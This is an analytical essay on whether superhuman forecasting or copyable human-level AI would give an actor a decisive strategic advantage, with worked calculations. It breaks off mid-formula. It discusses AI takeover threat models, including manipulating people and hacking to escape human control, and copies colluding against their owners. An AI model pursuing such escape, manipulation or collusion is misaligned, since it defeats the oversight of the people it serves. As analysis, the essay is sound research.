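# Which AI capabilities would give a decisive strategic advantage: prediction or general human-level intelligence

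## What it means for a capability to be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals large enough for its holder to override all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term to ask whether a single company, state or machine could dictate to everybody else, and which AI capability would bring that about.

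Many people expect a decisive strategic advantage to go to whoever first builds general human-level intelligence, the ability to do roughly the whole range of cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it. Others think a narrower ability, such as forecasting world events or outmanoeuvring other actors, could arrive sooner and matter more. A third group doubts that better thinking of any kind gives that much power. These people often misunderstand one another because "decisive" and "intelligence" can each mean several things.

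### A lead over whom, and how large

Bostrom links a decisive strategic advantage to a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world that is strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. A project with such an advantage could set up a singleton, but Bostrom treats whether it would want to as a separate question. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. For example, a terrorist group might use a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, but a democracy would not, so pimpale calls the weapon decisive only for the terrorist group. This definition helps in judging the threat from a particular actor, but separating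 ability from will, as Bostrom does, works better for judging capabilities, because the weapon is the same whoever holds it.

A decisive strategic advantage is very hard to gain among states with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as a state's ability to get what it wants across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide this, because the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the narrower term "decisive military advantage" and identifies a similar obstacle, that the new system would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. An AI could more easily destroy civilisation than dominate it, and if it destroyed itself too, it would have caused about the worst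 catastrophe imaginable without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

Whether a capability is decisive also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI may well overwhelm a rival with current AI and yet fail against one whose AI is only slightly behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise rejects the idea of a finish line, arguing that if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, the US gains no decisive advantage by getting there a week earlier. A claim that some capability gives a decisive strategic advantage is therefore incomplete unless it states how far behind the rivals are.

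In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war. His estimate assumes a small team, and a state that already commands a fifth of the world economy would need a far smaller increase.

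### Intelligence, capability and power

In this debate, intelligence is the general quality of thinking that lets someone do more with less. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it with chess in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen can start a game without one of his rooks and still beat most people, because his better thinking makes up for the missing piece. A capability is the ability to do a particular kind of task to some standard, as a locksmith can open any lock in town. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. A landlord who can't pick a lock still has power over a building because he decides who lives there.

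That notion of power comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and is central to their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of accumulated knowledge and tools. They describe the fear of losing control to AI as having two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and power in the wrong hands leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will keep growing, and want to prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power. Writers who worry about superintelligence mostly think capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to give those systems the right goals.

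Grace adds a reason why capability may not bring power. All the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's labour, but if different parties control the copies, it is possible that no one has an advantage. The example of Carlsen's rook supports the opposite view. If enough intelligence can make up for missing material, then limiting a system's resources works only up to some gap in skill. Chess favours that argument because both players can see the whole board and neither can get outside help. Much of the dispute is about how far the example applies to politics and markets.

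### Four senses of "decisive"

A capability is *sufficient* if gaining it, with everything else unchanged, would give an actor a decisive strategic advantage. The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s is a natural test. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If readers can doubt that the atomic bomb was sufficient, sufficiency is a high standard for prediction to meet.

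A capability may be decisive in the sense that it is *necessary*, so that nobody gains the advantage without it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on "strategically superhuman" agents (AI agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategy), makes a similar claim about existential risk, which is that AI agents will not pose one until some are at least as good as humans at strategy. A necessary capability can be useless by itself, as oxygen is for making a fire without fuel.

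Some people call a capability decisive if it is the *first to cross a dangerous threshold*, even if later ones would be more powerful. pimpale expects an actor bent on domination to take the first workable route rather than wait for a better one, since rivals may catch up in the meantime.

Finally, a capability can be decisive by being *most valuable at the margin*, meaning that a small improvement in it would add more to an actor's position than a small improvement in anything else. A restaurant with a superb chef and no waiters gains most from hiring a waiter, even though waiters aren't what makes a restaurant great. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes an open research question of roughly this type, about which applications of AI, other than automating AI research, would give a state strategic advantages at less risk of extinction.

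A capability can be called decisive because adding it would help an actor most, or because it would be enough on its own to subdue rivals. Suppose one adviser to a foreign ministry holds that forecasting is decisive, and a colleague holds that general human-level intelligence is. The first adviser reasons that the ministry already employs thousands of competent people but keeps misjudging what other governments will do, so better forecasts would help it more than anything else. The colleague reasons that even excellent forecasts do not build power stations or write software, so forecasting alone will never subdue anybody. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "decisive". A study of how much ministries gain from better forecasts would bear on the first adviser's claim but not on the colleague's.

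*Not all capabilities will be created equal* equates humanity's defeat with the day someone creates a strategically superhuman agent with neither compatible goals nor enforced limits. A reader objected in the comments that an agent on a laptop, with bad goals and little money, would not achieve much. The author replied that strategic skill depends on the situation, so the laptop agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This answers the objection, but it makes capability and power the same thing, so the warning that such an agent would be dangerous becomes almost true by definition.

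### Predicting, planning and acting

Prediction is any inference about what one has not yet observed, including what lies behind a closed door or which word comes next in a sentence. Forecasting is a kind of prediction that assigns probabilities to stated future events that people can later check, such as a 30% chance that a named government falls before March. Planning means working out a series of steps towards a goal, where later steps depend on earlier ones, and revising them as things change.

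Strategic action means pursuing distant goals in the real world, against or alongside other actors, with the resources one has. According to *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, this currently requires modelling and predicting the world, especially people and groups; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building; and robust planning and gathering of resources over years. Forecasting and planning are only parts of this, so someone can be excellent at either and still be very bad at strategic action as a whole. For example, an analyst might forecast crises accurately but be unable to persuade ministers to listen.

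General human-level intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over essentially any operation that otherwise needs a human mind. The 2026 paper builds on Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework, which distinguishes how capable a system is from how general it is and requires both for AGI.

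"Human-level" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the objection that humans supply no fixed standard, because they differ in education, culture and access to tools, and each is good mainly at the tasks their surroundings trained them for. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains as its standard. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months earlier, scored 57% by that standard. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Newer models may explain some of the difference between these two results, but most of it probably comes from the definitions used.

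Whether AGI would be decisive depends partly on how it is defined. If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence already exists and several developers sell it, yet none of them overrides its rivals. By their definition, then, general intelligence is not enough for a decisive advantage when rivals also have it. Anyone who still thinks AGI would be decisive must be using a stricter definition or assuming that only one actor has it.

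### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, they count as intelligent anything that does two jobs: prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is acting to bring about some outcome. The stock market predicts in a narrow field, short-term share prices. The chess program Stockfish steers in another, since it checkmates its human opponent whatever they try.

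Predictions are all tested against what actually happens, so two excellent predictors with the same information end up close together. Agents that are equally good at steering can still aim for different outcomes, as two generals on opposite sides of a war may. The companion site formalizes this distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, anyone who pursues some outcomes over others without waste behaves as if they had probabilities for what might happen and a utility function, a set of numbers for how much they value each outcome. Observation can correct the probabilities, but nothing comparable corrects the utility function, so more data and computing power tend to fix an AI's mistakes about the world without bringing its goals closer to what people want.

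The theorem concerns behaviour and implies nothing about separate parts inside the machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect to find any. In their view, good prediction requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict a new effect must design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. They offer this as a warning to anyone who hopes for a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. The warning is stronger for a system that must gather its own information than for one that forecasts from what other people have already gathered.

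### Scoring a forecast

Scoring forecasts objectively requires a rule that rewards honest reports, and the most obvious rule doesn't. Suppose an AI's reward equals the probability it gave to whatever then happened, and it believes an event is 80% likely. If it reports 80%, it gets 0.8 eight times in ten and 0.2 twice in ten, which averages 0.68. (The companion site gives 0.64 because it omits the second term.) If it reports 100%, it averages 0.8, so it does better by exaggerating. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, the AI does best by reporting what it believes. The total reward is then also the same whether the forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

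People who study forecasts of world events mostly use a different rule, the Brier score. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$, and lower is better. Honesty pays under this rule as well. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

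$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first term is zero when the forecaster reports the true probability. The forecaster cannot change the second term, which is the simplest example of irreducible error, the error that remains because the outcome is partly random or chaotic.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not much of an achievement, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

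### Three imaginary systems

Three hypothetical systems can represent the rival claims. The description of each has to include the size of the lead, because a system that only one actor has is a different case from one that rivals will copy within six months.

The pure predictor only outputs probabilities or descriptions. It makes no plans and pursues no goal in the world. Its forecasts are more accurate than any person's, but they can still be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be wrong, but no human could say whether it is too high or too low. In its strongest version, the pure predictor is that far ahead of people, while in a weaker version it is only more accurate on average and people can still spot some of its mistakes. Its owner can ask what would follow from each of a thousand courses of action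 and then choose among them. If that could give an otherwise ordinary owner a decisive strategic advantage, prediction would be sufficient.

The copyable worker has general human-level intelligence. It does any cognitive job about as well as a competent professional and never better than the best professionals, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Any advantage it gives must come from the number of copies, their cost and the hours they work.

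The lopsided strategist is better than the best human organisations at strategic action but poor at much else. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that it may be unable to solve a Rubik's cube but can pay or persuade somebody who can. If such a strategist could gain a decisive strategic advantage, general human-level intelligence would not be necessary for one. Any claim about the strategist has to specify its starting resources, so that its skill is not confused with its power. Starting with a laptop and a few hundred dollars is different from starting with ten billion dollars. Even the reader who brought up the laptop agreed that a system with that much money and better strategy than any human could do "a fair bit of damage".

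## The case for general human-level intelligence

An AI that could do one professional's job about as well as the professional would not worry any government. The case for general human-level intelligence is about what its owner could do with a great many of them. It has four steps:

1. A general system can do any cognitive job that a person can do, so it can replace human labour wherever the work doesn't need a body.
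2. Its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and can make them work faster than people do.
3. The copies can earn money, do scientific research and design better AI, all of which leads to more copies or better ones.
4. So whoever has such a system first can acquire every other useful capability, including forecasting and strategy, before anyone else catches up.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes an early version of this argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His machine starts far above people, while the machine in the four steps only matches them, so the argument for human-level systems has to rely much more on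 numbers.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of Grace's guide, summarises what each is for.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
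| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control, influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any single intelligence agency would not yet qualify. By this standard, an actor with the strategizing or technology superpower would already be close to a decisive strategic advantage, so the question is how anyone would get such a superpower.

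Bostrom argues that an AI can use one ability to acquire others. An AI that is excellent at AI research but hopeless with people could build itself social skills. He writes in *Superintelligence* that for a system that can increase its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", including empathy and political acumen. One reader of Grace's guide suggested that an AI could also use superhuman social manipulation to get human researchers to improve it, or use hacking or economic productivity to get the money to pay them. The reader thought that human-level strategy would be enough for all of this.

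If every superpower leads to the others, though, it doesn't matter much which one comes first, and the argument supports an AI that excels at hacking just as much as one with general human-level ability. The best reason to prefer the general system is that each of these routes also requires some ordinary competence at other things. The same reader noted that an AI needs some basic ability to navigate the economy to turn new technology into wealth. Another reader pointed out that an AI that excelled at trading shares might make billions of dollars, but would have to buy and run companies to get much further. A generally human-level system has ordinary competence in all these areas. A narrow system has to rely on people for it, which works only while they are willing to help.

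*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the EA Forum, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing three meanings of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity something like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. According to the essay, an AI would be likely to gain all six superpowers only if it were intelligent in the first sense, since a system good only at prediction and planning might never learn to use language well or to manipulate people.

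But the same essay argues that this broad meaning makes a rapid intelligence explosion highly unlikely. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no single quantity that a machine could raise to make further increases faster. Someone would have to improve each skill in the right way and the right balance. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several skills at once, and that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all of our ability to reason.

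Developments since 2018 mostly support the commenter. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that as developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. Amodei has a commercial interest in this being true. Even if he is right, he is describing what happens when people spend more on training, and a machine that tried to improve itself on fixed hardware might still run into the essay's problem.

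### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not need superpowers to defeat humanity. He imagines a system that can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer, and not much more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

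Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a quantitative trader, so the copies could earn money and rent hardware for more copies until there were billions. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks they might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet, and argues that if those people would worry us, the AIs should too.

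An obvious objection is that software has no body. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies, pay for property and operate robots remotely, and Amodei adds that people already get a lot done through others they have never met. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a harder objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving them any spectacular power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks why it should not be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

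Davis's objection weakens arguments from genius more than it weakens Karnofsky's. In the discussion under the guide, one participant suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at storing knowledge and passing it on, which need not have much to do with general intelligence. If so, copies of an AI have a great advantage over human apprentices. Each apprentice has to learn the trade from the beginning, but a developer can give what one copy learns on the job to all the others.

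Karnofsky's argument is about AIs that cooperate against humanity. One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep each other in check. He answers that the AIs might side with one another, whoever owns them. This answer doesn't help a company or state that wants a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals, because it needs its own copies to obey it and would have to overcome its rivals' copies. For a company or state, the argument from the number of copies works only if its rivals have far fewer.

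### How many copies

Anyone can redo Karnofsky's calculation with different inputs. Computing work comes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose that training a system takes $C$ FLOP over $T$ seconds. The computers that trained it then perform $C/T$ FLOP per second, and after training they can run the system instead. If one copy needs $r$ FLOP per second to work at human speed, the number of copies that can run at once is

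$$N = \frac{C}{T\,r}.$$

Take a training run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. This lies between the largest runs that *Counting AGIs*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, projected for 2025 and for 2026. The post gives 100 days as a common length for such runs. For the cost of a copy, take $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a common but very uncertain estimate of the computing power of a human brain. Then

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{100\times86{,}400}\approx5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP per second},\qquad \frac{5.8\times10^{19}}{10^{15}}\approx58{,}000\ \text{copies}.$$

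A copy that runs all 168 hours of the week does the work of about four people working 40 hours each, so 58,000 copies equal roughly 240,000 full-time employees. For a company with 5,000 staff, that is about a 50-fold increase in labour. Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

The answer moves in proportion to each input:

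| Change to the calculation | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 58,000 |
| Training took $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP | 580,000 |
| A copy needs $10^{14}$ FLOP per second | 580,000 |
| A copy needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second | 5,800 |
| Training took 200 days | 29,000 |
| The owner has as much computing power again outside the training run, and uses all of it | 116,000 |

If the same training run took more days, its owner must have slower computers, which can run fewer copies of the model afterwards.

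Karnofsky assumed $10^{30}$ FLOP for training and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run a copy. Dividing the first by the second gives $10^{16}$ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The same division with the inputs above gives about 16,000 years. Karnofsky's result is 20,000 times larger because he assumed 2,000 times as much training compute and copies that need a tenth as much compute to run.

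He was also imagining the computers of about 2036. *Counting AGIs* extends a projection by the research group Epoch AI, in which the largest possible training run reaches $1.9\times10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030, when electricity becomes the limit, and $2.6\times10^{30}$ in 2036. If training takes 100 days and each copy needs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, the computers used for those runs could run about 22 million copies in 2030 and 300 million in 2036. So Karnofsky's figure is reasonable for the date he chose. But it doesn't fit a forecast that general human-level intelligence will arrive very soon, because the sooner the first such system arrives, the fewer copies its owner can run at the start.

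That conclusion could fail if a copy needs much less computation than a brain, and $r$ is the least certain of the inputs. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) count tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write, instead of relying on estimates of the brain's computation. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to some 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Their combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300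 million.

When they apply the brain estimate to the same hardware, they get about 100,000 workers, which is about 70 times fewer than 7 million. (They put the gap at 500 times, which doesn't match their figures.) A factor of 70 would turn 58,000 copies into about 4 million. But the 7 million workers can only do tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and a system that could do everything might need many more tokens for the hard parts.

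Forecasts with much higher numbers usually assume that copies will become cheaper or faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that, after large gains in efficiency, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. Those geniuses are well beyond human level, so his conclusion does not apply to 50 million competent professionals. Also, on given hardware, making each copy ten times as fast generally means running about a tenth as many. This is still worth doing when the work has to happen in sequence, as in a long proof.

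### Whether "human-level" is the right threshold

In this argument, human-level AI arrives as a single event, but AI skills are uneven. When chess programs first beat the best grandmasters, they were probably worse at judging a position, and won because they could search far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best humans had a weakness that let intermediate players win once they knew about it. Before those programs existed, people would have assumed that a Go champion must notice whatever an intermediate player notices.

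The same kind of substitution could happen in research. A good scientist has a sense of which ideas are worth trying. A system without that sense might try every promising idea at once and keep what works. It could speed up science enormously while still failing some test of general intelligence, so people who wait for AI to pass the test before worrying may wait too long. The lack of an ability is reassuring only if the dangerous activity requires that ability. The Go programs are also a warning to the owner of an uneven system, because rivals in a war or a market will look for its weaknesses, a problem that doesn't arise when the system is studying chemical reactions.

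Because AI capabilities are uneven, a system that matches people at its weakest skill will probably be far ahead of them at most others. The copying calculation assumes a worker who is never better than the best professionals. This helps isolate the effect of having many copies, but nobody is likely to build such a worker. A real system that could do everything people can do would be more powerful than the calculation suggests, and narrower systems would have become powerful before it.

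Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, recommends in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* that people talk about particular capabilities, such as long-term planning, scientific research and manipulation, instead of "intelligence". She says the word makes people think of consciousness, or of being good at mathematics, when being good at politics may be closer to what would let a system overpower humans. In the interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel similarly complains that most of the classic arguments rely on fuzzy, abstract concepts, including general intelligence.

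Krakovna accepts that an AI could have these capabilities separately, but she expects them to develop together as systems grow, and more general entities to dominate less general ones. Humans drove other species to extinction through language and technology, even though some animals may be more "intelligent" in some ways. When a commenter asked why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception, one reply was that the skill is a side effect of making language models useful and good at modelling the world. If capabilities do arrive together, "human-level" is a crude label for roughly the right moment, but it is a bad label if they arrive years apart.

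### The last human bottleneck

Defenders of the human-level threshold have a good reply, which is that work goes at the pace of its slowest step. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of some project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use, the whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If AI does 90% of the work on a project and people do the rest, the project goes 10 times as fast. At 99% it goes 100 times as fast, however many copies of the AI the owner adds. The human limit disappears only when AI does the last 1% too. On this view, a system that can do everything is much more valuable than one that can do nearly everything, because work no longer has to wait for people. *Counting AGIs* similarly argues that companies could use a 90–95% general system throughout the economy, but that the missing 5–10% might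 include frontier science, without which the system could not improve itself.

The reply assumes that the remaining steps stay the same, but a project's managers would rearrange the work to need fewer of them. It also shows less than its defenders want. To automate a process such as AI research completely, a system has to do every step of it, but doesn't need unrelated skills such as writing poetry. Full generality is needed only to remove people from every process at once, or when no one can tell in advance which skills a process will require. The second case is common in war and politics, so the reply is stronger there than in research.

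Once AI replaces human workers, something else becomes the slowest step, and in AI research that may be computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that digital researchers and experiments use the same chips, so a laboratory has to choose between them. If experiments limit progress, and the digital researchers' ideas are no better than those of the best humans, the laboratory should run no copies. This is a problem for the human-level argument, because its 58,000 copies are by definition no better than the best humans. The objection is weaker for an owner who lacks good researchers, and it doesn't apply to copies doing other work, such as earning money for more chips.

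Physical work is slower still. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that even a country of geniuses would run into the limits of building hardware and running biological experiments, though he still expected a large group of very clever people to speed up progress drastically. But gaining a military advantage over other states would require manufacturing and testing weapons, which would give those states time to respond.

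### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a company gets general human-level intelligence six months before anyone else and runs the 58,000 copies from the original calculation. They would do about 120,000 years of full-time work in that time. Denain and colleagues put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so the copies would do about as much work as those people would in 12 years. If labour were the only constraint on AI research, this would be an enormous lead. But if progress depends mainly on experiments that need the same chips the copies run on, the company might gain little more than its original six months.

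*Counting AGIs* lists five reasons why self-improvement might not immediately follow human-level AI. AI might reach a plateau near human level, a government might order a pause, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Developers might hold back because of their own safety commitments, or need many months for the next training run. Some of these are more likely just as AI reaches human level, because politicians would then find AI hardest to ignore. If self-improvement were delayed, existing hardware would keep the number of copies roughly fixed, and a few hundred thousand extra workers would be valuable to a state but would not put it in charge of other states.

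Amodei thinks the loop has already started, because AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next systems. If so, the leader will not go from ordinary software to a human-level workforce overnight, and its rivals will have systems that are nearly as good. Garfinkel doubts that a single system's capabilities will jump massively, as they often do in the classic scenarios. Without such a jump, the first company to reach general human-level intelligence would face rivals with tens of thousands of slightly worse AI workers, and its advantage would depend on how much the skills their systems still lacked were worth.

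## How better prediction turns into money and power

The pure predictor gives its owner only probabilities. The case for preferring it to tens of thousands of copied workers is that every decision depends on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A general who attacks at dawn is predicting where the enemy will be, and a company that builds a power station is predicting the price of electricity in twenty years. Somebody who forecasts better than everyone else should therefore make better decisions about everything, including whom to hire and which research to fund.

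### What a forecast is worth

Economists call this benefit the value of information. It is the payoff that someone can expect if they choose after hearing a forecast, minus the payoff they can expect if they choose without it. If $a$ is an action, $x$ is what happens, $s$ is the forecast and $u$ is the payoff, the value is

$$V=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,x)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,x)].$$

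A forecast lets a decision-maker choose the best action for each possible prediction, instead of having to choose a single action for all cases.

Suppose a shipping company can send a cargo through a strait or by a longer route. The strait route earns \$10 million if the strait stays open and loses \$10 million if it closes. The longer route earns \$4 million either way. The company puts the chance of closure at 20%. The strait route is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$ million dollars on average, so without a forecast the company chooses it. If the company knew in advance whether the strait would close, it would take the longer route only in those cases and would average $0.8\times10+0.2\times4=8.8$ million dollars. Perfect foreknowledge is worth the difference, \$2.8 million.

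A real forecaster is right only some of the time. If theirs is right equally often whether the strait is going to close or stay open, the forecasts are worth this much:

| How often the forecaster is right | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| 60% | nothing |
| 70% | \$0.52 million |
| 80% | \$1.28 million |
| 90% | \$2.04 million |
| 100% | \$2.80 million |

A warning from the forecaster who is right 60% of the time raises the chance of closure from 20% to 27%. But the long way round is worth taking only if that chance is above 30%, so the company would ignore the warning. The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that information is of value only if it can affect action. In this example, forecasts become valuable at about 63% accuracy, and each percentage point after that adds \$76,000.

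Even a perfect forecast can't be worth more than \$2.8 million to this company on this voyage, because the company has only two routes to choose from. If it had fifty ships facing the same choice, it would gain fifty times as much from the same forecast, and if it had no ships, it would have nothing to reroute. Because the value of better forecasts grows with what an actor can already do, they may well be the most valuable improvement available to a large government, but it is much harder to see how they could be enough for an actor that starts with very little.

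The example is also easier than many real decisions, because the company's choice has no effect on the strait. A government considering sanctions needs to know what will happen if it imposes them and what will happen if it doesn't, but it will observe only one of the two. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that people can ask an AI forecaster causal questions like these, but that nobody has an ironclad way to grade the answers. A forecaster's good record on questions that people can check is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it answers the questions that matter most to a strategist.

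### How fast an edge compounds

Someone with no ships can still profit from predicting whether the strait will close, by betting on it. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) calculated how fast a gambler with better information can grow his money. The gambler has a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the results are always correct, he stakes everything and doubles his money with each game. If some are wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but that average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and he is certain to go broke eventually if he keeps doing it. Kelly has him stake a fixed fraction of his money each time instead.

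Let $p$ be the probability that he wins a bet and $f$ the fraction of his wealth that he stakes. A win multiplies his wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so over many bets the logarithm of his wealth grows on average by

$$g(f)=p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. This is largest where its derivative is zero, which means

$$\frac{p}{1+f}=\frac{1-p}{1-f},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=2p-1.$$

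If he wins 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his wealth. Putting $f=2p-1$ back into the formula gives the best possible growth rate,

$$g=\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Kelly's main result is that this equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it. The gambler needs $\ln2/g$ bets to double his money:

| Chance of winning at even odds | Fraction staked | Growth per bet | Bets to double |
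|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0002 | 3,465 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.005 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 34 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.131 | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.693 | 1 |

Going from 60% to 55% halves the gambler's edge over a coin toss but quarters his growth. For small stakes $\ln(1+f)\approx f-f^2/2$, so his growth rate is $g(f)\approx(2p-1)f-f^2/2$. The best stake is about equal to his edge, $2p-1$, which gives a growth rate of about $(2p-1)^2/2$. With half the edge, he makes half as much on each dollar he stakes, and his best stake is half as large.

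A forecaster only slightly better than the market therefore needs many bets. At 60%, a person who finds one good bet a year takes 34 years to double their money, while a program that can place ten a day, one after another, takes less than four days. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

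The odds matter as much as the forecaster's accuracy. If the market gives an event probability $m$ and its true probability is $p$, Kelly's formula for growth without a bookmaker's cut becomes

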